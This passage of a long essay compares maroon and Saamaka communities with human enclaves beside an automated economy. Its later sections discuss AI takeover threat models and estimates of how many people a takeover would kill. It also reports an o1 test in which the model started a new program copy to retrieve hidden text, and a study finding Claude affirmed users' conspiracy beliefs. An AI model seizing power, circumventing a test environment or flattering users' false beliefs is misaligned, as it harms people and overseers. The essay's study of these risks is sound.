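Many historians have described the treaty maroons as guardians of slavery. Ptak's *Jamaican Maroons in the Eighteenth Century*, a student's textbook chapter that draws on this work, describes their "eager collaboration" against people still enslaved. Ptak cites the historian R. C. Dallas, who wrote in 1803 that most slaves hated the maroons. The sociologist Orlando Patterson called Cudjoe "a completely unnecessary sellout". Others, including the historian Michael Craton, reply that no maroon community could survive permanent war, so its leaders had to accept terms.

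Sivapragasam's thesis challenges the belief that maroons closed the mountains to later runaways. In the 1750s a runaway named Ancoma led a band that raided plantations in the east. Two women he had captured, one of them a maroon, brought about his death in 1759, but three years later the Assembly was still complaining of runaways in the same area. Jack Mansong, known as Three-Fingered Jack, also led a band, although in legend he is a lone bandit. Maroons killed him in 1781, but an accomplice called Dagger stayed free for about a decade.

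The maroons were also divided. Some rebelled against the new alliance in 1742 and 1754, and Trelawny Town fought beside runaways in 1795. Sivapragasam finds that some of these runaways won their freedom as a result, which does not fit the claim that all enslaved people had turned against the maroons.

The two views are partly compatible. Maroons could be very useful against a revolt, when the colony urgently needed fighters, and still be poor at routinely catching runaways. It is harder to tell how many escapes the threat of capture prevented. Runaway bands continued to form, but many more might have if the maroons had stayed at war with the colony and welcomed recruits.

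### What co-optation bought

Peace gave people in the maroon towns safety and room to grow. The recorded maroon population rose from 1,037 in 1817 to 1,332 in 1829, while the enslaved population fell. Healthy mountain air and productive farms probably explain much of the difference, but the maroons could not have benefited as much from either during a war.

Some of what made these communities secure harmed people outside them. A runaway who joined Cudjoe in 1738 could stay free under the treaty, but one who arrived in 1740 could be turned in for a reward. Runaways could still build their own refuges, but the best-defended communities on the island were now officially closed to them.

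The maroons' position also came to depend on slavery. Hunting runaways earned them money only as long as people kept trying to escape, and by the nineteenth century some maroons owned slaves themselves.

The maroons became less useful to the government when slavery ended in the 1830s. In 1842 the Assembly passed a law to divide their common land into private plots and merge them with the rest of the population. Charles Town and Scott's Hall lost some land under the law, but the more remote Accompong and Moore Town largely ignored it. The government called on maroons for the last time in 1865, when they helped to put down the Morant Bay Rebellion and captured its leader, Paul Bogle. This service had helped to protect the maroon communities, but they survived after it ended, probably in part because nobody thought their remote land was worth another war.

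### What an automated economy might want from people

Slaveholders needed men who could fight in the forest, but whoever ran an automated economy would probably not need human soldiers or trackers. They might still want other things from people for a while.

One thing a community can offer the stronger side is legitimacy, meaning that people accept the rulers' right to rule. Winning acceptance takes less effort than guarding every power station, so rulers have reason to give something in return for it as long as people can strike, sabotage or revolt. Acceptance would matter less to them as machines made resistance less damaging. Human owners might still want approval because people like to feel admired, but that motive might be absent in an economy with no human owners.

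Votes would be valuable while elected governments controlled land, taxes and the police. An AI company might offer voters a good deal for a law that let machines hold public office or command troops. But voters could make that bargain only once, because afterwards their votes would give them much less control. They would do better to demand land or a share of the company in advance than to accept a promise of yearly payments.

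Laws could also require a human to approve certain decisions, such as a court judgment or the use of force. People might keep these jobs well after machines could make the decisions better, since changing the law takes time and rival blocs might insist on human signatures. They would have real power only if they could understand a decision and safely refuse to approve it. Maroon captains kept their titles after the superintendents took over, but by the end of the eighteenth century the superintendent of Scott's Hall ran the town without any maroon officers.

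People might also help to control other people. Machines could take over much of the surveillance quite early, but a frightened person might still confide in a neighbour rather than a machine. Human informers and persuaders could keep some value until machines could win trust equally well. This work would also disappear if resistance did, much as the maroons' work of hunting runaways ended with slavery.

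All these services would add to $S$, the value of a treaty's services in the model. Suppose a harmless enclave provides services worth 10 and receives gifts worth 5. The stronger side gains 5, compared with zero from leaving the enclave alone. If the services fall in value to 3, the stronger side would lose 2 by continuing, so it stops giving gifts. The enclave may still be safe if its land is poor or hard to take. But if it has admitted resident agents and given up its weapons by then, it will be easier to attack than when the bargain began.

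### Rewards that divide people

A stronger power can buy the help of some communities against the others. Suppose ten enclaves each hold land worth 10 to their own people, and an outside power needs one of them to help it take the land of the other nine. It could pay the helper 12 and gain land worth 90 to the people who lost it.

Fear could make an even smaller offer enough. If each enclave thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that another will accept first, refusing is worth only 5 on average. An enclave might then accept an offer of 6 with a believable promise of safety, even if it would have preferred that everyone refuse.

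Enclaves could make betrayal less useful by keeping their defences separate, so that none knew enough to expose the rest. They could also agree to take in people from any enclave that lost its land, which would make it less risky to refuse to betray the others. This agreement would be hard to keep if some enclaves were much poorer than others, because the poorest would have the most to gain from a reward for betrayal.

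### Drift from within

An enclave could also come under outside influence without anyone planning it, if its members adopted outside technology because it worked. Some Amish businesses already use AI for this reason. Each use might be sensible, but together they could leave the community relying on systems that outsiders control.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some large-scale evidence about how AI use affects people's judgement. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

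Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations instead of reading them themselves. In a test, more than 95 per cent of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's, which is not a very demanding standard on a four-level scale.

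A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' elaborate claims that they were victims of a conspiracy. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

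The risk was greatest in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with at least a moderate risk more favourably than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

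The study documents harm to some individuals but does not compare Claude with other sources of advice, such as friends or social media. It also provides no evidence that an AI was trying to gain control over a community. The higher approval ratings matter most for an enclave, because they suggest that members might neither notice a loss of judgement nor want to reverse it.

How this would affect a whole community is speculation. Suppose 100 members vote on whether to sell some land, and 51 oppose the sale. If they all consult the same AI and it persuades two of the 51 to change their minds, the sale goes through. Human advisers can mislead people too, but they are less likely to push everyone in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the results reflected human values less well. Families in an enclave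 who refused to use AI might then fall behind their neighbours.

Losing a skill does not always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues do not count someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. That is reasonable for an individual, but an enclave would have to consider who controlled the satellites. It could run an AI on its own computers so that outsiders could not switch it off or change it without permission. But outsiders would probably still have trained the AI, and the enclave would need some people who could check its advice without asking another AI.

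## Growth of the surrounding economy into the community's land

The Saamaka of Suriname made peace with the Dutch in 1762, and no army has conquered them since. But over the past sixty years they have lost control of much of their territory to a dam, to companies with government permits and to people who arrived on new roads. This is encroachment, the loss of a community's land or resources to outside users as the surrounding economy grows.

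The Saamaka are fairly good evidence about what weakens autonomy, because they are the same people on the same river before and after the change. For about two centuries after the treaty, their forest was slow to reach and outsiders wanted little from it except timber and, later, gold. Then outsiders found more valuable uses for the land and cheaper ways of getting there. The Saamaka's autonomy has weakened even though their population has grown to about 60,000 in Suriname today, ten times as many as all the colony's maroons in 1738.

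### The Afobaka dam

In the 1960s a hydroelectric dam at Afobaka flooded half of Saamaka territory, according to Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting*, which uses an older spelling of the name. About 6,000 people had to leave, and many went to new "transmigration" villages. Most of the electricity went to an aluminium smelter that the American company Alcoa ran near the coast.

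Saamaka leaders later sued Suriname over their land. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), their lawyers alleged that the Saamaka had never consented to the dam, that the water had covered sacred sites and graves, and that the transmigration villages had no access to electricity. They also alleged that the state was planning to raise the water level, which would force more people out.

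The Court affirmed the Saamaka's right to their land but did not rule on the dam, which had caused their largest loss of land. The Inter-American Commission, a separate body that had brought the case, had mentioned the dam in a single sentence, so the judges treated it as background.

A smelter needs a great deal of power but relatively few workers. The Saamaka lost their villages to an industry that needed their river valley for power but had little need for their labor. Humans sidelined by an automated economy would be in a similar position.

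### Concessions and roads

The Saamaka had a treaty but no registered title to their land. A constitution from the 1980s made all untitled land and natural resources the property of the state, as ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* explains. In the 1990s the government gave private companies concessions to log and mine inside Saamaka territory without asking the people who lived there.

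Roads made the forest much easier to exploit. In *Suriname's Saamaka tribe turns to mapping and documenting*, Grattan (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Hugo Jabini, a Saamaka land rights campaigner, grew up in a village with no road to the capital. The trip there for further schooling included four days on a boat. In the late 1980s, new roads began to cut such journeys to hours. The Palmera road began expanding in 2022 despite Saamaka opposition, and is now about 253 kilometres long, according to the community's own mapping. Jabini said it had pushed deep into the forest "within a couple of months".

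The Saamaka can use roads to reach schools, hospitals and customers, but roads also let in heavy logging machinery, which would have been hard to take up the rapids by canoe. Grattan describes a Saamaka patrol that found an abandoned excavator, fitted with an attachment for tearing down trees, halfway up a mountain the men had believed was untouched.

Suriname's tribal territories have lost nearly 154,000 hectares of forest since 2001. Maroon and Indigenous peoples there claim more than 10.5 million hectares that the law does not recognise as theirs, according to Inside Climate News' *Want To Fight Climate Change?*. If the two figures cover roughly the same land, the loss comes to about 1.5 per cent. From a helicopter, the damage looked far less extensive than in Colombia, Peru or Brazil. The Saamaka still have most of their forest outside the valley behind the dam, but they have lost much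 of their power to keep outsiders out.

### The 2007 judgment

An association of Saamaka leaders and twelve village captains complained to the Commission in October 2000. Suriname argued in 2002 that they had not tried every remedy in its courts, according to a law-review chronology, *Saramaka People v. Suriname*. The following year the Saamaka asked the Court to suspend all logging and other development on their land while the case continued. Suriname later argued that the captains should have consulted their paramount chief before complaining, and the Court rejected this too. The state also maintained that it already recognised the Saamaka's "privilege" to the land. A government can usually take back a privilege, so this was much less than the Saamaka wanted.

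In November 2007 the Court ruled that Suriname had violated the Saamaka's property rights. It ordered the government to mark out their territory and give the people as a whole collective title to it. The government must also consult the Saamaka about any project on their land, assess its effects and share the benefits, but it needs their consent only for large projects that would have a major impact. Both ENDS summarises this part of the ruling as a ban on concessions without the inhabitants' permission, which is a little broader than the actual duty. Even full compliance would therefore leave the state some power to develop the territory.

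The government is still far from full compliance. The Court was still supervising the case in November 2011 (Rivera Juaristi 2012, *Saramaka People v. Suriname*), and Both ENDS found that little had changed by the tenth anniversary. *Securing Afro-Descendants’ Land Rights Can Protect Latin America’s Forests* (Jabini et al. 2026), written for the World Resources Institute, reports that Suriname has still not legally recognised the territory of any Maroon or Indigenous people. The Court has no surveyors or police of its own to mark the boundary or keep bulldozers out.

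### The new law on living areas

In 2026 President Jennifer Simons proclaimed a law to protect the areas where Indigenous and tribal peoples live. Parliament had passed it in 2017, when Simons was its speaker, but two governments then left it unproclaimed, according to *Jordan eist uitleg over afkondiging Wet Bescherming Woon- en Leefgebieden* (Gallant, 2026). Genevieve Jordan, the member of parliament who complained about the delay, belongs to ABOP, a party with mainly Maroon support. The law remained unproclaimed even while ABOP was part of the second government.

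Once an area comes under the law, the state can no longer issue mining, gold, sand or timber concessions there. Times of Suriname's *Regering en VIDS zetten overleg voort* reports that Edgar Dikan, chair of the president's working group on land rights, described this as the state deliberately limiting its own powers. Simons wanted to stop officials from granting rights "overnight" in or near these areas, according to Starnieuws' *Simons kondigt bescherming woongebieden en strengere aanpak illegale activiteiten aan* (2026).

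Indigenous village leaders asked Simons not to proclaim the law. Starnieuws' *VIDS keert zich opnieuw tegen Wet Bescherming Woon- en Leefgebieden* (2026) reports their objections that protection would extend only 5 to 10 kilometres from a village, that the land would remain state property, and that outsiders would keep rights the government had already given them. A circle of that radius covers about 79 to 314 square kilometres. Hunting grounds and sacred places can be much further away, and the leaders feared that the state would treat everything beyond the circle as free to give out. Seven organisations also warned that the government could use a temporary law as an excuse to delay real land rights, according to Times of Suriname's *Stichting Mulokt warns government*.

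The government accepts that the law does not grant collective title. Times of Suriname's *Grondenrechten inheemsen en tribalen blijven op onderhandelingstafel* describes a statement in which it promised more talks on title, final boundaries and the legal position of traditional leaders. Jordan was not satisfied, and said the communities felt as if somebody had put them in a cage. The law probably helps a village if nobody has yet licensed the land around it, but it does much less for one that already has a mine next door.

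### Mapping the forest

Satellites would make it hard for an enclave to hide, but a community that doesn't need to hide can use them to monitor its land. The Association of Saamaka Communities uses satellite images, GPS and patrols to find intruders. Sara Ramírez, a researcher who works with the association, told Grattan that the images had shown changes in places so remote that local people at first struggled to believe it. Sharper images later confirmed activity in one of those places.

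Saamaka clans are also mapping the areas that they have traditionally closed to farming, in a project called Apaki. They hope the maps will persuade the government to recognise their system of managing the forest. But the maps don't give them legal title to the land, and a community that finds an illegal mine still needs somebody to shut it down. Opposing miners can also be dangerous, and Jabini reported receiving a death threat.

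The state may come to value Saamaka monitoring. Suriname has promised to keep 90 per cent of its forest, and John Goedschalk, an adviser to the president, said the monitoring could help enforce the rules "where the State alone cannot reach." He also pointed to a moratorium on new gold concessions and said that talks with Saamaka leaders would take place in October, but Jabini knew of no plans for them.

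In the model of the stronger side's choice, forest monitoring would be a service, $S$, much as catching runaways was in Jamaica. Drones could eventually take over this work. Outside interest in preserving forests may also fail to protect the people who live in them. Mongabay's *The Future of Suriname's Rainforests* (2026) includes carbon projects, along with mines and farming settlements, in the wave of proposals now facing Suriname's forests.

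### Brazil and Colombia

Suriname might be an unusually bad case. Brazil's 1988 constitution promised title to its surviving quilombos, Black rural communities, many of them founded by people who had escaped slavery. Yet Inside Climate News reports that recognised Afro-descendant territories cover just under half a per cent of Brazil, or roughly 4 million hectares. Another 9.1 million hectares of community land there are unrecognised. Colombia has done better, with about 5 per cent of the country recognised and 1.76 million hectares still unrecognised.

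Jabini and his co-authors estimate that Afro-descendant communities across Latin America look after at least 205 million hectares and hold collective title to about 5 per cent of that land. Lack of title is therefore common in the region. Suriname is among the worse cases, while Colombia shows that governments can do a good deal more.

Land can gain value suddenly, as it did at Alcântara, on Brazil's northern coast. Alcântara lies close to the equator, where Earth's rotation gives rockets the most help. In the 1980s the air force cleared land there for a launch centre and moved about 300 quilombo families to planned villages inland, away from the shore where they had fished. The Inter-American Court ruled against Brazil in a judgment published in 2025 and ordered the government to give the communities title to about 78,000 hectares.

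People who chose that coast as a refuge in the nineteenth century could not have known it would be a good place to launch rockets. People choosing a remote valley for an enclave today would likewise have to guess what uses machines might have for it decades later.

### Why peace did not protect the land

In the model, a harmless community is safe when $L \le C/p$. Hydropower, timber and gold raised $L$, the value of Saamaka land, and roads lowered $C$, the cost of taking it. This weakened the autonomy the Saamaka had won by fighting, even though nobody defeated them.

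The change in the law also mattered. Suriname became independent in 1975, and the new state claimed the resources of the interior. But the dam was built before independence, and a legal claim to a forest that nobody could reach would have been worth little. The value of the resources and access to them probably explain more of the economy's expansion into the land than the law does, although one people's history is not enough to separate these causes neatly.

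The model also treats land as something the stronger side takes all at once, so it leaves out piecemeal loss, which the Saamaka know well. Suppose a territory is worth 100 but would cost 150 to conquer because its people would fight, so it is safe from invasion. A logging company may want only a hundredth of it, worth 1, and could get in by road for 0.2. The people are unlikely to start a war over so little, and a hundred such companies could take the whole territory for a total of 20.

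Maroons used to respond to small intrusions with raids, which frightened settlers away from whole districts. The Saamaka now use maps, complaints and lawsuits, which are far less dangerous for everyone but work only if a government acts on them.

### A thousandfold growth in ten years

The world economy currently doubles about once every 25 years. An automated economy could grow much faster if machines built more machines without waiting for people. If its output doubled every year, ten years of growth would multiply it by

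$$2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

Suppose that the automated economy's output doubled every year, and that its factories, mines and power plants covered a thousandth of the world's land at the start. If its need for land grew in step with output, it would need all of the land after ten years. If the land needed for each unit of output halved every two years, it would still need 32 times as much as at the start, or about 3 per cent of the total. Poor and remote places would probably be safe for longest, because machines would use the most convenient sites first.

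Output can grow without taking up more land. Rich countries earn much of their income from services and software, and several have more forest now than a century ago. The economy may also never grow fast enough to double every year, since mines and power plants take time to build even with tireless workers.

Much slower growth could still be too fast for the defences the Saamaka have used. Their case took seven years to reach a judgment. An economy that doubled every year would grow 128-fold in that time, and even one that doubled every five years would grow about 2.6-fold. The slower economy would grow a further 14-fold in the 19 years the Saamaka have since waited for their title.

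### Losing land without force

Rising demand for land can displace owners even if nobody threatens them. A family with a 50-acre farm worth $5,000 an acre pays $2,500 a year at a property tax rate of 1 per cent. If companies looking for data centre sites bid the price up to $100,000 an acre, the tax rises to $50,000, which may be more than the farm earns. If prices doubled every year, they would reach that level in a little over four years.

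The family could sell its land for $5 million and might be much better off, but its community could not afford to replace the land at the new price. Tenants do worse than owners because they face higher rents and have no land to sell.

Energy prices could have a similar effect. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year pays $1,500 at 15 cents each. If automated firms could profitably pay $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, the household would have to find $15,000 or use much less. An enclave with its own solar panels would avoid that bill, but it would still pay more for fertiliser, steel and anything else that takes a lot of energy to make.

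Tax exemptions would help. So would collective title of the kind the Court ordered for the Saamaka, if its rules stopped members from selling plot by plot. Neither protects a community from damage that starts outside its borders. In 2026 pollution in the Saramacca River, west of the Saamaka's own river, killed huge numbers of fish. Starnieuws reported that people living there could not use the water and had stopped fishing, and that the government had arranged food parcels. These residents had become more dependent on the state without giving up any land.

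### The sunlight argument

One reason for hope is that an economy that spread into space would have access to vastly more energy than Earth receives. The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth blocks only a disc of radius $R$ on a sphere whose radius is the distance to the Sun, $d$. Earth's share of the light is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2=\left(\frac{6{,}371\text{ km}}{2\times 149{,}600{,}000\text{ km}}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times 10^{-10},$$

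or about one part in two billion. An economy that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth's share alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has argued that a sacrifice being small is not in itself a reason to make it. Someone with $200 billion would lose only about $90 by giving away the same fraction, but strangers cannot get $90 from a billionaire just by pointing this out. The billionaire needs some motive to give, and whether AI systems would have one is a separate question. Because the loss would be so small, though, a very weak motive could be enough.

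The argument also assumes that the economy has already moved into space. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, and Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to equal the sunlight reaching Earth and about 44 years to equal the Sun's whole output. Machines might start moving into space well before the thirteenth year. Until they did, nearly all the sunlight they could use would be the sunlight reaching Earth, and panels on the ground would probably be cheaper than panels in orbit.

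In Duvenaud's example, the single acre of sunlight that falls on a commune could run millions of digital minds. As a rough check, an acre in a fairly sunny place receives about 800 kilowatts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. Panels that converted a fifth of it would supply 160 kilowatts, enough for about 8,000 minds if each used roughly 20 watts, as a human brain does. Running a million would require minds more than a hundred times as efficient as a brain, which may be possible. Even 8,000 is far more than the number of people who could live off an acre.

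Leaving a few enclaves alone would reduce the economy's output much less than leaving the whole planet alone. If people kept 1 per cent of Earth's land and sunlight, and output fell by 1 per cent as a result, an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about five days. But people in the enclaves would also need clean air and a bearable climate, which depend on what happens everywhere else.

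Heat would be one of the first problems. After ten doublings, machines would use about 20,000 terawatts. If they got this from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm Earth, including the enclaves, by very roughly 10°C. Preventing that would mean limiting energy use on the other 99 per cent of the planet, which could constrain the machines far more than leaving the enclaves their land.

### A vote against a data centre

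People can still keep data centres out of some places by voting. On 3 November 2026, Upper Sandusky, Ohio, voted down a $900 million data centre, according to Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people took on a $900 million AI data*.

The result is good evidence that a small community can block a rich industry today, but much weaker evidence that local opposition reduces the total amount of building, because a company that loses in one county can try another. State governments can also overrule towns, and might do so more readily if suitable sites became scarce.

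Companies could also offer more money. The project in Upper Sandusky would have cost about $136,000 per resident, so a developer who set aside a tenth could have offered each resident $13,600. If a site became a hundred times as valuable, the same share would come to $1.36 million each. Many people would find that hard to refuse, and a majority could accept it on behalf of neighbours who wanted to stay.

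Upper Sandusky's decision counts because officials and courts will carry it out. They answer to voters, and the state still depends on people like those voters for taxes and work. The Saamaka won a binding judgment in 2007 from a court that Suriname's governments could ignore without serious consequences. Voters beside an automated economy could also see their decisions ignored if their government no longer needed their taxes and work.

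## Restraint on the stronger side: morality, law and public opinion

A government may leave a community alone even when it could take the land and gain from it. Accompong could not keep the Jamaican army out today, but the town still runs many of its own affairs, probably in part because the government would look very bad if it sent soldiers. The Amish exemptions from American law also depend on this kind of restraint.

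The model of the stronger side's choice left restraint out. Let $W$ be what the stronger side would give up to avoid attacking a harmless community. An attack is then worth $pL-C-W$, and the community is safe when

$$C+W \ge pL.$$

The harmless enclave that was easy to attack, with $L=40$, $p=0.95$ and $C=5$, is protected only if $W$ is at least 33. If its land were worth only 6, a $W$ of 0.7 would be enough. Weak scruples can therefore protect an enclave on poor land, but stronger ones are needed as the land's value rises.

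### British opinion and the end of slavery

In March 1796, members of the House of Commons criticized Jamaica's use of Cuban dogs in its war against Trelawny Town. The colony's defenders replied that the dogs had ended the war by frightening people rather than mauling them. Most of the townspeople had surrendered by then, and the criticism did not get them their land back.

The campaign against slavery achieved far more. In 1833 Parliament voted to free about 800,000 people across the empire and paid their owners £20 million, roughly 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. No foreign power made Britain do this. But fear of revolt contributed alongside moral feeling. As many as 60,000 enslaved people had joined a rebellion in Jamaica that began at Christmas 1831, and it convinced many in Britain that slavery was becoming too dangerous to keep. The people Parliament freed received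 no compensation, and most had to go on working for their former owners without pay until 1838.

Emancipation left the maroons in an odd legal position, because freedom no longer set them apart. The 1842 act to divide their common land would also have made them British subjects with the same rights and duties as everyone else. Sivapragasam's history of the treaty towns ends in that year.

A lawmaker could defend the act as equal treatment. But maroons who gained the rights of subjects lost the protection of communal land, which no neighbour could sell. The United States later tried the same policy on a much larger scale with the Dawes Act of 1887, which split tribal land into family plots. Many of the act's supporters thought of themselves as friends of Native Americans, yet Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. People who care about the members of a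 community as individuals can still badly damage its autonomy.

### Accompong and the Jamaican state

Accompong largely ignored the 1842 act, so its legal position stayed unclear. Since Jamaica became independent in 1962, the town has had to press its claims on a government that most Jamaicans regard as their own, rather than on a colonial power.

The dispute sharpened after Accompong elected Richard Currie as its colonel, or leader, in 2021. Currie presents himself as Cudjoe's successor under the treaty and calls the town a sovereign state. Sapiens reports that he campaigned against an American company's plans to mine in Cockpit Country, and that his attempt to keep police patrols off maroon farmland led to confrontations with officials. In January 2022 the prime minister, Andrew Holness, rejected the claim, saying that Jamaica had no sovereign authority except its government.

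The two sides also disagree about how much land is at stake. Sapiens describes 500 square miles of mountains as the Accompong Maroons' home, while the 1,500 acres in Cudjoe's treaty equal about 2.3 square miles. The larger area matters a great deal to other Jamaicans because Cockpit Country supplies 40 per cent of western Jamaica's fresh water.

So far the government's restraint has kept people in their homes, but it has not given them the power to keep out police or mining companies, which is a large part of autonomy.

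### Peoples who refuse contact

Uncontacted peoples depend on restraint far more than Accompong does, because their spears and bows could not stop a modern state. They are Indigenous groups that avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. They generally know that outsiders exist, and many have good reason to fear them.

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries, including 124 in Brazil. Survival is a campaigning organisation, and its figure for Brazil is higher than that of Funai, the Brazilian agency for Indigenous affairs, which in the early 2020s listed 114 reports of isolated groups and had confirmed only 28. The true number is hard to establish because officials have to confirm that a group exists without meeting it.

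Until 1987, Funai tried to make contact by leaving out metal tools as gifts until people came forward. Diseases to which those people had no immunity often followed. According to Survival International, disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. In 1987 Funai adopted a policy of no contact except in an emergency. Its staff work out where a group lives from footprints, abandoned shelters and flights over the forest. The government can then close the area to outsiders, and guards watch the rivers that lead into it.

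The legal argument for no contact is based on consent. International standards require a people's free and informed consent before anyone logs or mines their land. Nobody can ask an uncontacted people for consent without making contact, so Survival concludes that all such activity on their land is unlawful. Governments differ in how far they accept this, and the laws are generally stronger in South America than in Asia.

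India has a similar policy for North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, where perhaps 50 to 200 people live. It stopped sending expeditions with gifts in the 1990s and bans boats from coming within a few miles. In 2018 an American missionary repeatedly tried to contact the islanders and they killed him, according to a Latin America Bureau article on Survival's findings, but India left them alone.

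### How restraint fails

The same government has been much less careful on Great Nicobar, an island farther south. It plans a huge development there, including an industrial port, although most of the island's Shompen people are uncontacted. Great Nicobar is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes, whereas North Sentinel has no harbour and nothing that anyone is known to want. The islands differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that India shows more restraint when it has little to gain from developing an island.

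A state that respects a people's land must also stop others from taking it, which costs money every year. Brazil's Yanomami territory, where at least one isolated group lives alongside contacted communities, is about the size of Portugal. The land remained legally protected under President Jair Bolsonaro, from 2019 to 2022, but his government weakened Funai, which reduced enforcement, while the high price of gold made illegal mining more profitable. An estimated 20,000 illegal miners moved in. The next government sent troops and police to remove them.

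Survival finds that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of uncontacted groups, mining more than 40 per cent and drug gangs more than 30 per cent. AP's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) reports that much of this happens where the state offers no effective protection. Survival, the source of the forecast in AP's headline, expects nearly half the groups to disappear within ten years if present threats continue. Campaigners have a reason to stress the worst case, but the threats are well documented.

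Public opinion can sometimes restrain companies where the state does little. About 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, where companies mine nickel. Survival International began a campaign in 2023, and one major partner has since withdrawn from the mining. Such pressure works on companies with reputations to protect, but not on illegal gold miners, because they have no brand that people could boycott.

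Some of the danger comes from people who care a great deal about these groups. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six of the groups. They may sincerely want to save the people they visit, but could still kill most of them by bringing influenza.

### What it would cost an AI to spare humans

Sidelined humans with nothing to sell and no way to threaten anyone would also depend on the stronger side's restraint. The hopeful argument is that a powerful AI or its owners would care about them at least slightly, and that this would be enough because the AI would give up very little by sparing them.

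An economy that spread through space would give up very little by leaving Earth its tiny share of sunlight. Delay might matter as well, because an AI that kept Earth habitable would have to build more slowly at first. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that sparing humans would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources. He was replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

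A rough calculation supports this. Because the universe is expanding ever faster, a probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies now up to about 17 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a year's delay would lose a share of roughly

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V}\approx\frac{3\,\Delta r}{r}=\frac{3}{1.7\times10^{10}}\approx1.8\times10^{-10}.$$

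That is about one part in six billion, and a month's delay would lose a twelfth as much.

These are shares of everything an AI could ever reach, so they understate the sacrifice while its economy is still on Earth.

### Would an AI care at all?

An AI would need a motive to give up even a tiny share of its resources for people, and Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that this motive matters far more than the size of the solar system. The human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could easily provide that.

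Yudkowsky expects companies to replace an AI that is content with less, because one that works harder would earn them more. He gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 by asking it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model found another weakness, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence at a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources for itself.

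Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI systems would not spare Earth applies only if they do not care about people, and Christiano doubts that they would be completely indifferent. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, on protecting wild places, honouring gods that most people don't believe in, and many other things. Christiano suspects that advanced AI will have similarly messy preferences, and that some small part of them will favour the civilisation that built it. Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about advanced AI, agreed with nearly all of this, but neither found it reassuring overall. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

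Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny amount about humans, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human interests. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that people care a little about many odd things. But it argues that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target, and that an AI is unlikely to acquire a value just because its training data mentions it.

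There is little evidence on whether an AI would be kind or indifferent to weaker beings. Humans are the only highly capable minds whose treatment of weaker ones can be studied over centuries, and they show some kindness to creatures that cannot repay it. AI systems might pick up some of this kindness from the human writing they learn from, but their training also rewards results, and nobody can yet tell how much kindness would survive that. It therefore seems hard to justify either near-certainty that an AI would be wholly indifferent or reliance on its goodwill.

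The case for slight care is much stronger if people own the machines. Rich countries give about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in foreign aid, millions of times the share Christiano discusses. Owners might be selfish, but few would refuse to give up a billionth of their wealth to keep everyone else alive.

An AI may also have selfish reasons to spare people. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests that an AI might do so in case it meets aliens, or their AI systems, that would judge it by how it had treated its makers. This argument depends on the strangers caring how the AI treated much weaker beings. Jamaica's colonists broke their word to Trelawny Town and still had no trouble finding people to trade with afterwards.

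### Whether slight care would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put numbers on the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that AI systems that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. This leaves a chance of about 70 per cent that the systems would have such a motive and that it would be enough. After adding other dangers, such as deaths during the takeover, Greenblatt expects that a takeover would kill about half of all people, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. The numbers are guesses, but they show that someone can think AI systems would probably care slightly about humans and still expect a catastrophe.

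A reader objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending slightly on it. A shopper to whom peaches are worth $5 and apples 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. By one estimate, an AI from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, so a billionth of its resources would be about four galaxies. The AI would have to want Earth left alone more than anything else it could do with those galaxies.

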